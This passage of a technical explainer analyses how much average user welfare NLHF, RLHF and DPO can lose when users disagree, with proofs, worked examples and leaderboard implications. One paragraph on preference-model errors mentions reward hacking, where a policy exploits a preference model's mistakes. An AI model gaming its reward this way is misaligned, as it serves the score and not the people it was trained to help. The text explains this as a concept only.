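Suppose NLHF has unlimited data, so it works with the exact win rates. Let M(π₁, π₂) be the average win-rate margin between an answer drawn from π₁ and one drawn independently from π₂.

The first step is to show that the game's value is zero. Let v be the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can keep the first player's average payoff from exceeding v, and so can guarantee an average payoff of −v. Both players choose from the same set of policies, and swapping their policies only flips the sign of the margin, so each can guarantee as much as the other. Therefore v = −v, so v = 0.

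The NLHF policy is one that achieves this guarantee, so M(π_NLHF, π₂) is at least 0 for every π₂ within the limit. Now let π₂ be π*, the policy with the highest average utility within the limit. A margin is twice the win rate minus 1, so dividing by 2 gives

E[p(x ≻ y)] − 1/2 ≥ 0,

where x comes from π_NLHF and y from π*.

Next, apply the linearisation lemma to each pair of answers:

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ_β · AvgUtil(y)).

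The right-hand side is linear, so averaging it over the draws of x and y replaces the utilities of single answers with the utilities of the two policies. Combining this with the previous inequality gives

0 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(π_NLHF) − ℓ_β · AvgUtil(π*)),

and rearranging gives

AvgUtil(π*) / AvgUtil(π_NLHF) ≤ L/ℓ_β.

NLHF can lose this much. In the population where every comparison is a 50/50 split, all policies tie, so even a policy that never gives the best answer is an equilibrium. But NLHF loses nothing in the earlier example of a detailed and a short answer. The detailed answer wins 63% of comparisons at the same β, so each player gives it as often as the limit allows, which is 50% of the time. This is also the allowed policy with the highest average utility.

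### What the proof doesn't depend on

The bound holds for any sampling distribution μ, since μ doesn't affect a pair's win rate. Gölz and colleagues show that it also holds when developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly rather than independently, and when users compare all the pairs within a larger set. A user can make several comparisons, with any correlation between them. NLHF doesn't require knowing β either, since it uses only the win rates.

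The starting model and the limit τ matter only because they determine which policies are allowed. The NLHF policy, its opponent and the benchmark all come from this set of allowed policies, so changing the set changes all three. According to Gölz and colleagues, the proof requires only that the set be closed and convex. Convex means that if two policies are in the set, so is every mixture of them. The proof would therefore still hold if developers replaced the KL limit with a limit on another distance measure, such as χ² divergence, or added a rule that at least a fifth of answers must be short.

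The argument requires the set of allowed policies to be convex. Take the three-answer cycle from earlier, without noise, and suppose the model can only give A every time, B every time or C every time. Each policy loses two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others, so none ties with both of the others. The equal mixture ties with all three, but it isn't allowed. The KL ball is convex, but the set of policies that a neural network can represent may not be. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model can represent any distribution over answers.

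### Training with a penalty

With the penalty that developers use in practice, the first player's payoff becomes

M(π₁, π₂) − λ D_KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + λ D_KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues proved that a regularised game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium. No policy that is at least as close to the starting model can beat the equilibrium policy on average. If one did, a player could switch to it, win more comparisons and incur no larger penalty, but no player can gain by switching at an equilibrium. The equilibrium policy is therefore also an equilibrium of the game with a hard limit on divergence from the starting model, if the limit is set to that policy's own divergence.

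Corollary 8 in Gölz and colleagues' paper then follows from Theorem 7. It guarantees that penalised NLHF delivers at least ℓ_β/L times the average utility of the best policy that moved no further from the starting model.

The developer cannot use this guarantee to choose the penalty λ, as the example with two answers shows. The starting model gives the detailed answer 10% of the time, and λ determines how far training raises that share. With λ at 0.115, the share rises to 50% and users get an average utility of 0.45. With λ at 1, it rises only to 12.5% and users get 0.34. Each policy is the best that can be reached without moving further from the starting model, so both have a perfect ratio of 1.

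### Limited data

With finite data, NLHF has to estimate win rates. Its policy's estimated win rate against the best policy is at least 1/2, so if every estimate is within η of the truth, the true win rate is at least 1/2 − η. This error lowers the guaranteed average utility by η/(βL), which is 4η/β.

For example, suppose developers draw pairs evenly from ten answers and collect one comparison from each of 100,000 users. Each of the 45 pairs comes up about 2,000 times, and all the estimated win rates are very likely to be within 4 percentage points of the truth. With β at log 99, the guarantee falls by at most 0.035. If one answer has a 1% chance of being drawn, its pairs come up about 220 times each, and the typical error in their win rates is three times as large. This is why the error term in Theorem 7 depends on the rarest answer.

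Comparisons from new people help more than extra comparisons from the same people. Someone who sees the same pair twice may give the same answer both times, and Gölz and colleagues' bound allows for this. Extra comparisons per user stop reducing their error term after about 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of drawing the rarest answer. With ten equally likely answers, that is 100 comparisons per user.

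Choosing pairs more carefully can reduce the data needed. Brodkey and colleagues analyse a training method for groups of users that also works if the whole population is treated as one group. In its active version, one answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other is a random alternative. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to m − 1, where m is the number of possible answers, compared with m(m − 1)/2 if pairs are drawn evenly. With 1,000 answers, these factors are 999 and 499,500. The active version needs fewer comparisons because it avoids pairs of answers that the model is unlikely to give.

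### The voting rule behind NLHF

For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no KL limit, NLHF is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing it in 1965 and Fishburn with developing it systematically in 1984. A maximal lottery is a random choice among options that no other random choice beats in average majority margin. The same condition defines the Nash policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the connection and argues for replacing RLHF with maximal lotteries.

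They argue from properties that social choice theorists want from a voting rule. In their example, five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda rule gives a colour one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF follows the Borda rule here and favours red, but the maximal lottery always picks blue, which a majority ranks first. Without green, the Borda rule would pick blue too, so adding a colour that nobody ranks first changes its result.

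In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that their approach was more reliable than standard RLHF at following majority preferences and handling cycles and irrelevant options. But the option a majority prefers can have a lower average utility than another option. Suppose that the two people who put red first value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0, and the other three value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.94, compared with 0.6 for blue, but the maximal lottery chooses blue because three of the five people rank it first.

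NLHF picks the option with the highest average utility here if people's choices are noisy. With β at log 99, the three people who slightly prefer blue still often choose red, and red wins 63% of its comparisons with blue. Red also beats green, so the Nash policy always picks red. If those three people valued red at 0.1 instead of 0.9, their rankings would be the same, but blue would have the higher average utility and would win about 59% of its comparisons with red. The Nash policy would then pick blue.

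The welfare guarantee therefore comes from applying the voting rule to noisy comparisons, and it doesn't hold without noise. In the earlier four-option election, for example, the maximal lottery always picks C, which is worth nothing to anyone.

Adding an exact copy of an answer also doesn't change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to the answer and its copies. This matters because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can affect the lottery, no matter how close they are to the original. The distortion bound still applies because it holds for any list of answers.

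### Finding an equilibrium for a language model

A computer can find a maximal lottery over a short list of answers by linear programming, with one variable for each answer. A language model has far too many possible answers for that. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to consider this learning problem and reduced it to finding equilibria in a reinforcement learning problem with several agents. Later methods mostly use self-play, in which the model trains against opponents derived from its own current or earlier versions.

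The simplest kind of self-play trains each new version of the model to beat the previous one, and it can cycle without ever improving the model. In the noiseless cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If the first version always gives A, the second gives C, the third gives B and the fourth gives A again. Every version wins two thirds of its comparisons with its predecessor, which looks like steady progress.

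Averaged over time, though, these versions give each answer with probability one third, which is the Nash policy. Many game-solving algorithms guarantee only that the average policy converges. To use such a guarantee directly, a developer would have to store every past version of the model and pick one at random for each reply, which would take an enormous amount of memory.

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to avoid this. Its opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model, made by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. For example, if there are two answers, and the current model gives the first one 90% of the time and the starting model 10% of the time, an equal blend gives it 50% of the time. The blend needs no intermediate versions, and Munos and colleagues proved that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Their proof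 covers the tabular case, in which training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, but not the neural networks in their experiments. They also tested Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a network whose parameters are a running average of those of past versions.

Other researchers soon proposed variants. Gölz and colleagues list several from 2024, including *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Swamy and colleagues and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* by Wu and colleagues. An online version of another method, Identity Preference Optimization, also approximates the same equilibrium. Munos and colleagues describe this online version as a special case of Nash-MD.

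More recent work has focused on making the final policy converge, and converge faster. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2025) as one method that guarantees this convergence for a game with a KL penalty. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) divides existing algorithms into those that guarantee convergence only for the average of all the policies and those that add a penalty at each update for moving away from the previous policy. The paper proposes an algorithm whose final policy converges without the extra penalty. To get the fast rate, however, the developer has to estimate a measure of how the population's preferences are structured and use it to set the step size.

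NLHF also takes more compute than scoring answers one at a time. To compare eight answers with each other, a preference model has to evaluate 28 pairs, while a reward model needs only eight scores. NLHF may need even more compute if the preference model tends to favour whichever answer comes first, because this bias breaks the proof's requirement that the margin flip sign when the two answers swap places. Running the model on both orders and averaging the results restores the symmetry but doubles the work.

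### If a rival can still win

Training will usually stop short of an exact equilibrium. Brodkey and colleagues work out what this costs. Suppose the strongest rival within the limit beats the trained policy by a margin of ε, meaning its share of wins minus its share of losses. A rival that wins 52.5% of the time has a margin of 0.05. The trained policy's margin against the best policy is then at least −ε. Using the linearisation lemma as before gives

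−ε ≤ 2β(L · AvgUtil(π) − ℓ_β · AvgUtil(π*)),

and therefore

AvgUtil(π) ≥ (ℓ_β/L) · AvgUtil(π*) − ε/(2βL).

With β at log 99, a margin of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed average utility by 0.022, and a margin of 0.20 lowers it by 0.087. How much this matters depends on how well the best policy does, because the subtraction is the same size whether the stakes are large or small. The last two columns of this table give the resulting upper bound on the welfare ratio:

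| Average utility of the best policy | Rival wins 52.5% | Rival wins 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 3.96 |
| 0.2 | 3.15 | no bound |
| 0.1 | 4.79 | no bound |

An exact equilibrium would have a bound of 2.34 in every row. "No bound" means that the guaranteed average utility has fallen below zero, so the guarantee is useless to the developer. The real loss could still be small, even for a policy that loses badly to its strongest rival, because that rival isn't necessarily the policy with the highest average utility.

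Measuring ε is difficult too. A developer can freeze the trained model and train a rival to beat it, which amounts to running RLHF with the win rate against the frozen model as the reward. If the rival wins 55% of the time, ε is at least 0.10. If it wins no more than half the time, a stronger policy may still exist that this training run didn't find.

### Errors in the preference model

These calculations use people's true win rates, but a language model trains against a preference model's predictions. Munos and colleagues suggest building the preference model by prompting a language model to choose between two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. If the preference model overstates the trained policy's win rate against the best policy by η on average, the guarantee falls by another 4η/β. When β is log 99, an error of 5 percentage points lowers the guarantee by 0.044.

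Accuracy on a typical test set may be a poor guide to η, because the error that matters is on comparisons between answers from the trained policy and answers from the best policy. The training data may contain few such comparisons, and training also favours answers that the preference model overrates. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its designers intended. But a policy can exploit mistakes in a preference model too, and an exact equilibrium of a faulty preference model may be far from an equilibrium of real preferences.

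### Why winning comparisons isn't enough

Researchers often compare trained models by win rate, as Munos and colleagues did. NLHF trains models to win comparisons, so a high win rate against RLHF is evidence that training worked, but not that users are better off on average, even if real users are the judges.

For example, suppose a quarter of users value the RLHF model's answer at 1 and the NLHF model's at 0, while the rest value the NLHF model's answer at 0.3 and the RLHF model's at 0. With β at log 99, the NLHF model wins 60% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.225, compared with 0.25 for the RLHF model. This is consistent with Theorem 7, which limits how much worse NLHF can be than the best policy but doesn't imply that NLHF beats RLHF on every prompt.

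Brodkey and colleagues could measure distortion directly for four coffees because people had rated them. They simulated one comparison per person for training and calculated average utility from held-out ratings. NLHF's average distortion was 1.28 for whichever group it served worst, although its guarantee covers only the population as a whole. The experiment avoids most of the difficulty of finding an equilibrium for a language model because it has only four options.

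## How much can RLHF and DPO lose when nothing holds them near the starting model?

NLHF has the same worst-case guarantee with or without a KL limit, but RLHF doesn't. RLHF is easiest to analyse without a limit, when it trains the model to always give the answer with the highest fitted score. Developers don't train models that way, but relaxing the limit moves the model towards that answer, so Gölz and colleagues study this case to test whether the answer is good for users on average.

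### The highest score goes to the Borda winner

Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair independently from μ and collect unlimited comparisons. The Borda score of x is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

BC(x) = Σ_y μ(y) · p(x ≻ y).

(If x is drawn against itself, it counts as half a win.)

At the best-fitting scores, no small change to r(x) can raise the likelihood of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition for each answer x:

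Σ_y μ(x) μ(y) · [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y)] = 0.

The scores therefore have to predict each answer's total wins correctly, but they can be wrong about how it does against particular opponents. Dividing by μ(x) gives

Σ_y μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = BC(x).

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

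*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for pairs drawn uniformly. The argument above extends it to any μ, as long as the two draws are independent. If developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly, each answer can face a different mix of opponents. The left-hand side is then a different function for each answer, and the result no longer holds.

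Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the result on synthetic data with noiseless choices. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone, while an option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so every option's average value equals its number. But 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, while 0.5 wins 60%. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and diverged from the average values.

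### When DPO gives the same result

Because DPO maximises the same likelihood as RLHF's reward-fitting step, the scores implicit in its policy also follow the Borda order. As λ falls towards 0, both methods put all the probability on the Borda winner, so they have the same distortion in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues note that Identity Preference Optimization also picks the Borda winner in this setting.

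This equivalence assumes a fully flexible policy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls that assumption "unrealistic" and instead treats people's choices as depending directly on the target language model's probabilities.

The equivalence also requires comparisons that cover every answer. DPO's objective depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that people compared. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equally often, but people compared only the first two. A policy that gives them 60%, 40% and 0% of the time fits the data as well as one that gives them 6%, 4% and 90%. DPO's objective therefore doesn't stop training from moving most of the probability to the answer that nobody judged. In RLHF, the reward model would score the third answer by generalising from the other two. That score could be wrong, but the KL penalty would limit how far the answer's probability could move.

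*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) works out which method does better when the models are less flexible:

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is still optimal, but RLHF may not be |
| Neither, with equivalent restrictions on both | The two perform equally well |
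| Neither, with different restrictions | Either can do better |

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both models are flexible enough. If the reward depends on only k of d features, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n for n comparisons, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about k log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these error rates are 1,000/n and 69/n, ignoring constants. However, these results measure performance against a single true reward, so they don't show which method has lower distortion when users disagree.

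*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a more general advantage for RLHF. It argues that if the model is misspecified by a small amount γ and the reward model has enough capacity, DPO loses at least order γ and RLHF loses at most order γ². In its example, γ is 0.08 and γ² is about 0.006. The claim can't be true for a fully flexible policy, because DPO and RLHF then return the same policy whatever the comparisons are, so it applies at most to restricted policies.

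### Why the upper bound is squared

Gölz and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the Borda rule's distortion is at most (L/ℓ_β)², the square of the bound for NLHF. The proof twice uses the linearisation lemma, which relates win rates to average utilities.

Let x̂ be the Borda winner and x* the answer with the highest average utility. AvgUtil(μ) is the expected average utility of an answer drawn from μ. Applying the lemma to x̂ against every possible opponent, and averaging over μ, gives

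BC(x̂) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(x̂) − ℓ_β · AvgUtil(μ)).

Every comparison has one winner, so Borda scores average one half over μ, and the highest score must be at least one half. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, which means

AvgUtil(μ) ≤ (L/ℓ_β) · AvgUtil(x̂).

With β at log 99, a typical sampled answer can be up to 2.34 times as good as the Borda winner.

Next, apply the lemma to x*:

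BC(x*) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓ_β · AvgUtil(x*) − L · AvgUtil(μ)).

Since x̂ has the highest Borda score, the upper bound on its score can't be below the lower bound on the score of x*. Rearranging gives

ℓ_β · AvgUtil(x*) ≤ L · AvgUtil(x̂) + (L − ℓ_β) · AvgUtil(μ).

Substituting the largest possible value of AvgUtil(μ) turns the right-hand side into (L²/ℓ_β) · AvgUtil(x̂). The best answer's average utility is therefore at most (L/ℓ_β)² times the Borda winner's, or 5.50 times when β is log 99.

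The proof for NLHF uses the lemma only once because NLHF's policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy. The Borda winner might lose to the best answer, so the proof for that case can compare the two only through their results against other answers, which adds a second factor of L/ℓ_β.

The extra loss depends on how good those other answers are. If they are worth nothing on average, the last inequality gives a bound of 2.34, the same as for NLHF. If they are as good on average as the answer RLHF trains the model to give, the bound is 3.69. It reaches 5.50 only if they are on average 2.34 times as good as that answer.

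### How bad RLHF can be

If there are only two answers, the Borda rule and NLHF both choose the one that wins more than half of their comparisons, even though it can have the lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users value this information at 1 and an alternative answer at 0, while the rest value the information at 0 and the alternative at 0.2. The grant information has the higher average utility, 0.20 compared with 0.16. But with β at log 99, it wins only 43% of comparisons, so both methods choose the alternative.

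With three or more answers, RLHF has a worse guarantee than NLHF. Theorem 5 shows that the Borda rule can't guarantee a distortion below

(L/ℓ_β) · [1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2)]

for any γ between 0 and 1. Here γ is a gap in utility that Gölz and colleagues choose to make the bound as high as possible. Since the logistic curve flattens, the fraction in the brackets is always greater than γ. The whole bracket is therefore greater than 1, and RLHF's guarantee is worse than NLHF's at every β. When β is log 99, the best choice of γ is about 0.431 and the bracket is 1.342, which gives a lower bound of 3.15.

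| β | NLHF's distortion | Lower bound for RLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 (log 99) | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

As β grows, the bracket approaches 2, so the lower bound for RLHF approaches β, while NLHF's distortion approaches β/2. (The caption of Gölz and colleagues' chart of these two bounds wrongly gives NLHF as the worse method. The theorem and its proof are right.)

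The proof uses three answers and three groups of users. With β at log 99, one version of it is:

| Share of users | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29% | 0.569 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.77% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.94% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average utility | 0.0307 | 0.0229 | 0.0099 |

Answers a and b tie because the first group's preference for b balances the second group's stronger preference for a. Answer c wins 50.01% of comparisons against b, because the third group slightly prefers c to b, but only 49.3% against a.

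If nearly all comparisons are against b, answer a wins about half of its comparisons, while c wins slightly more than half and becomes the Borda winner. RLHF then trains the model to give c every time, even though a is 3.11 times as good on average. Shrinking the third group's utilities towards zero raises the ratio to 3.15.

NLHF never gives c here, because a policy that sometimes gave c would lose to one that always gave a. NLHF can mix a and b, since they tie, but the best policy is at most 1.34 times as good as any such mixture.

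The example falls short of 5.50 because b would have to meet two incompatible requirements. For b to be 2.34 times as good as c without beating it, nearly all of b's value has to come from a few users who value it at 1. For a to be 2.34 times as good as b without beating it, b's value has to be spread thinly over many users. Some other population might still produce a distortion above 3.15, and Gölz and colleagues leave open the exact value between the two bounds.

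### The sampling distribution decides the winner

With the same three groups of users but equal sampling of the three answers, the Borda scores are 50.2% for a, 50.0% for b and 49.8% for c. RLHF then picks a, the best answer. It picks c only if b makes up more than about 98.5% of μ.

Developers seem unlikely to collect data this way. About 97% of the draws would pair b with itself, and developers would learn nothing from them. The scores of a and c would also be too close to distinguish with any realistic dataset. The population in the proof is useful for establishing the bound but a poor guide to what might go wrong in practice.

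But μ can favour one answer heavily without looking lopsided. Gölz and colleagues point out that copying an answer many times and sampling uniformly has the same effect as sampling the original more often. Here is a milder population, again with β at log 99:

| Share of users | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 29% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average utility | 0.518 | 0.380 | 0.219 |

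Answer a wins 50.4% of its comparisons with b and 68% with c, while c wins 52% of its comparisons with b. If developers sample these three answers equally often, a has the highest Borda score, or average win rate, so RLHF picks it. But suppose the list contains 30 differently worded versions of b, which users value equally, and one version each of a and c. If developers sample all 32 answers equally often, c wins 51.3% of its comparisons, a wins 51.0% and each version of b wins 49.9%, so RLHF picks c.

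RLHF now picks c, and average utility falls by a factor of 2.37, from 0.518 to 0.219, although nobody's preferences have changed. NLHF without a KL limit picks answer a in both cases because it beats every other answer.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Gölz and colleagues' paper among work on RLHF's undesirable properties, such as giving too little weight to minorities. In this example, though, a majority of users loses out, because the first two groups, 67% of users, prefer a to c.

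A developer could detect this failure by checking the fitted scores' predictions pair by pair. The scores predict that c would win 50.4% of its comparisons with a, but it wins 32%. If the developer spread 100,000 comparisons evenly over the 496 possible pairs, about 200 would be between a and c, enough to reveal an error of this size. Checking only overall accuracy would miss the error, because one badly predicted pair out of 496 has little effect on overall accuracy.

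### Leaderboards

Some leaderboards rank language models with the same kind of fit. Gölz and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena, where users submit a prompt and choose the response they prefer from two anonymous models. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the choices and ranks the language models by the resulting scores.

We can apply the theory to a leaderboard of language models by treating each model as an answer and each combination of a person and a prompt as a user. A model's average utility is then its usefulness across people and tasks, which Gölz and colleagues call its "usability". A leaderboard has no starting model or KL limit, so Theorems 2 and 5 apply directly if it draws pairs independently. With β at log 99, the most usable model could be about 3.15 times as usable as the top-ranked one, but never more than 5.50 times.

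The example with 30 rewordings also applies to model leaderboards. Suppose 30 of the 32 models are close variants of one another. A model that narrowly beats the variants could come first, ahead of a more usable model that beats it 68% of the time. This could happen without anyone trying to manipulate the ranking.

Chatbot Arena doesn't draw pairs independently, according to Gölz and colleagues, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. The upper bound of 5.50 therefore doesn't apply, and for some ways of choosing pairs the loss has no upper limit. They don't analyse the site's votes, so their results don't show that its rankings are wrong, but they are a good reason to publish win rates for individual pairs of models alongside the scores.

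Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would measure usability more accurately. With β at log 99, maximal lotteries keep their guarantee of 2.34 however the site chooses pairs, provided every pair comes up often enough to estimate its win rate. A maximal lottery would be enough to choose a model, but it only assigns each model a probability. Many models may get zero, so it wouldn't produce the full ranking people expect from a leaderboard.

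## Why can staying near the starting model make RLHF's loss much larger, and when does it not?

Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest fitted score, so errors in how the scores rank the other answers don't matter. The loss then grows no faster than β². A KL limit may prevent RLHF from giving that answer, so it has to choose among the rest. Gölz and colleagues show in Theorem 6 that the scores of the remaining answers can be wrong enough to make the loss grow exponentially with β.

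### One user in a thousand

Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers:

| Share of users | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Nearly everyone wants c, but the starting model almost never gives it, and gives a and b half the time each. The KL limit is log 2, which is just enough for training to make the model always give a or always give b. Giving c often would take a far larger divergence. Since a is about 100 times as good for users as b, the best policy within the limit gives a almost every time.

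However, nearly all the comparisons are against c. Both a and b almost always lose to it, but b wins about one comparison in 960 and a wins only one in 1,600. The 0.1% of users who want b nearly always pick it over c, but they pick a over c only half the time. This puts b ahead by 0.05 percentage points. Everyone else values a more than b by 0.1, but c is worth 1 to them, and the logistic curve is almost flat at such large utility gaps. Their chance of choosing a over c is therefore 0.012%, compared with 0.005% for b.

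To match these results, b's fitted score must be 6.86 below c's, and a's must be 7.38 below c's. These scores predict that b beats a 63% of the time. In fact, a beats b 73% of the time, but that pair is so rare in the data that the error barely affects the fit. RLHF therefore trains the model to give b.

NLHF uses the win rate between a and b directly. Neither player in its game can give c often, so both give a, and users lose almost nothing.

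RLHF would also have served these users well without the limit, because it would have given them c every time. With the limit, it leaves them worse off than the starting model, which gives them an average utility of about 0.05, 50 times what they get from b.

b scores higher than a only if c comes up at least 1,092 times as often as either of them. This can happen under uniform sampling if the list contains enough copies of c.

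### How the loss grows with β

In the full proof, the small group makes up 10/(10 + e^β) of the population, and everyone else values a at 1/β. Dividing a's average utility by b's gives

e^β / (10β).

The formula gives 220 when β is 10 and about 21,800 when β is 15, but only 2.2 when β is log 99. The last value is below NLHF's worst case of 2.34, so the formula alone doesn't show a problem at moderate values of β.

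A smaller group makes the ratio larger, but the group must be large enough for b to do slightly better than a against c. If the group is just above that size and everyone else's value for a shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises towards sinh(β)/β, where sinh(β) = (e^β − e^(−β))/2.

| β | NLHF's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit | RLHF's loss in this example with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
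| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 1.81 |
| 4.6 (log 99) | 2.34 | 5.50 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 1,101 |

The problem still exists at log 99, and the stakes can be substantial. Suppose 5.6% of users want only b, and the rest value a at 0.3 and c at 1. Then a has an average utility of 0.283 and b has 0.056, but RLHF still ranks b above a if nearly all comparisons are against c.

### How rare does c have to be?

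These losses assume that the trained model practically never gives c. But RLHF scores c far above the other two answers, so it will use any room within the limit to give c more often. It also has only a weak reason to prefer b to a, because their scores differ by just 0.52. The following table shows what RLHF does in the example with one user in a thousand, depending on how often the starting model gives c:

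| Starting probability of c | How often RLHF gives b | Average utility with RLHF | Best average utility within the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−5) | 61% | 0.112 | 0.142 | 1.3 |
| 10^(−10) | 79% | 0.046 | 0.107 | 2.3 |
| 10^(−20) | 95% | 0.010 | 0.100 | 9.7 |
| 10^(−30) | 99% | 0.003 | 0.100 | 35 |
| 10^(−40) | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.100 | 73 |

If the starting model gives c once in ten billion replies, RLHF's loss is still smaller than NLHF's worst case of 5.00 at this β. The probability of c must fall to around 10^(−40) before RLHF almost always gives b. Even then the ratio is below 100, because the few remaining a and c replies are worth so much more than b. Gölz and colleagues only had to prove that some small enough probability exists, so they used a much cruder condition. With the scores above, it would require a probability of roughly 10^(−270,000).

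Here a, b and c stand for kinds of answer, and the model gives a and b half the time each. For c to have a probability of 10^(−40), the model would have to avoid every possible wording of the answer that 99.9% of users like best, while the developers put that answer in nearly every comparison. It's hard to see how this could happen unless the comparisons came from a source other than the model. A probability that low is normal for one particular text. A reply of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), each with a 40% chance, has about that probability.

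In a less extreme example, β is log 99, 20% of users want only b, and the other 80% value a at 0.5 and c at 1. The average utilities are 0.4 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.8 for c. b scores higher than a once c comes up 14 times as often as either of them. If nearly all comparisons are against c and the starting model gives c once in a thousand replies, RLHF loses a factor of 1.2. This factor approaches 2 as the starting model's probability of giving c approaches zero. Losses of this size seem to me more worth worrying about than the exponential ones.

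### Comparing only neighbours

Gölz and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that RLHF's loss has no upper bound, whatever β is, when developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing each one independently from μ. This result is due to how the pairs are chosen, not to the KL limit.

Their proof uses three equally large groups of users and a chain of answers. Everyone values the first answer at 1/3. To make the next answer, take the group that likes the current one best, reduce its utility to zero, and raise the utility of each of the other two groups by a little less than half of what the first group lost. With β at 10, the chain starts like this:

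| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Win rate against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.315 | 54.5% |
| Answer 3 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.285 | 58.4% |
| Answer 4 | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0 | 0.246 | 62.6% |

Each answer in the chain beats the previous one despite being worse on average, because two moderate gains change more choices than one large loss. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted scores rise at every step and RLHF picks the last answer. Comparing answers 1 and 4 directly would expose the problem, since answer 1 wins about 61% of the time. NLHF's guarantee still holds in this case.

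A team that tests each new version of a model only against the previous version collects data of this kind. The loss grows slowly, though. By the tenth answer, average utility has fallen to 0.119, a 2.8-fold loss. After that, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the chain's length, so a 100-fold loss takes more than 5,000 answers. By then each answer's lead over the previous one is less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, which no realistic dataset could detect, so the practical concern is short chains.

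### The reply

Gölz and colleagues noted that the proof of Theorem 6 relies on a large difference between μ and π_ref. They left open how much RLHF can lose when the two are the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, takes up this question. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

It analyses RLHF with reward clipping and measures the mismatch by a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under μ and π_ref. If no answer's two probabilities differ by more than a factor of ten, for example, B can be log 10, or 2.3. Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for several ranges of the strength of KL regularisation. In a range they call representative, RLHF's distortion is of order

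β · B,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds match to that precision, so some populations really do lose this much. When μ and π_ref are identical, distortion is at most of order β. No method can do better than that by more than a constant factor.

The two papers are consistent. In the proof of Theorem 6, the logarithm of 1/π_ref(c) grows at least as fast as e^β, so B also grows exponentially with β. If B stays fixed while β increases, the new bound rules out exponential growth in the loss. In its summary for general readers, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents the results as theoretical support for using RLHF.

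Because B is based on log ratios rather than the ratios themselves, going from a tenfold mismatch to a hundredfold one doubles B instead of multiplying it by ten. But the bound gives only the order of growth, so a developer can't calculate a guaranteed ratio from β and B.

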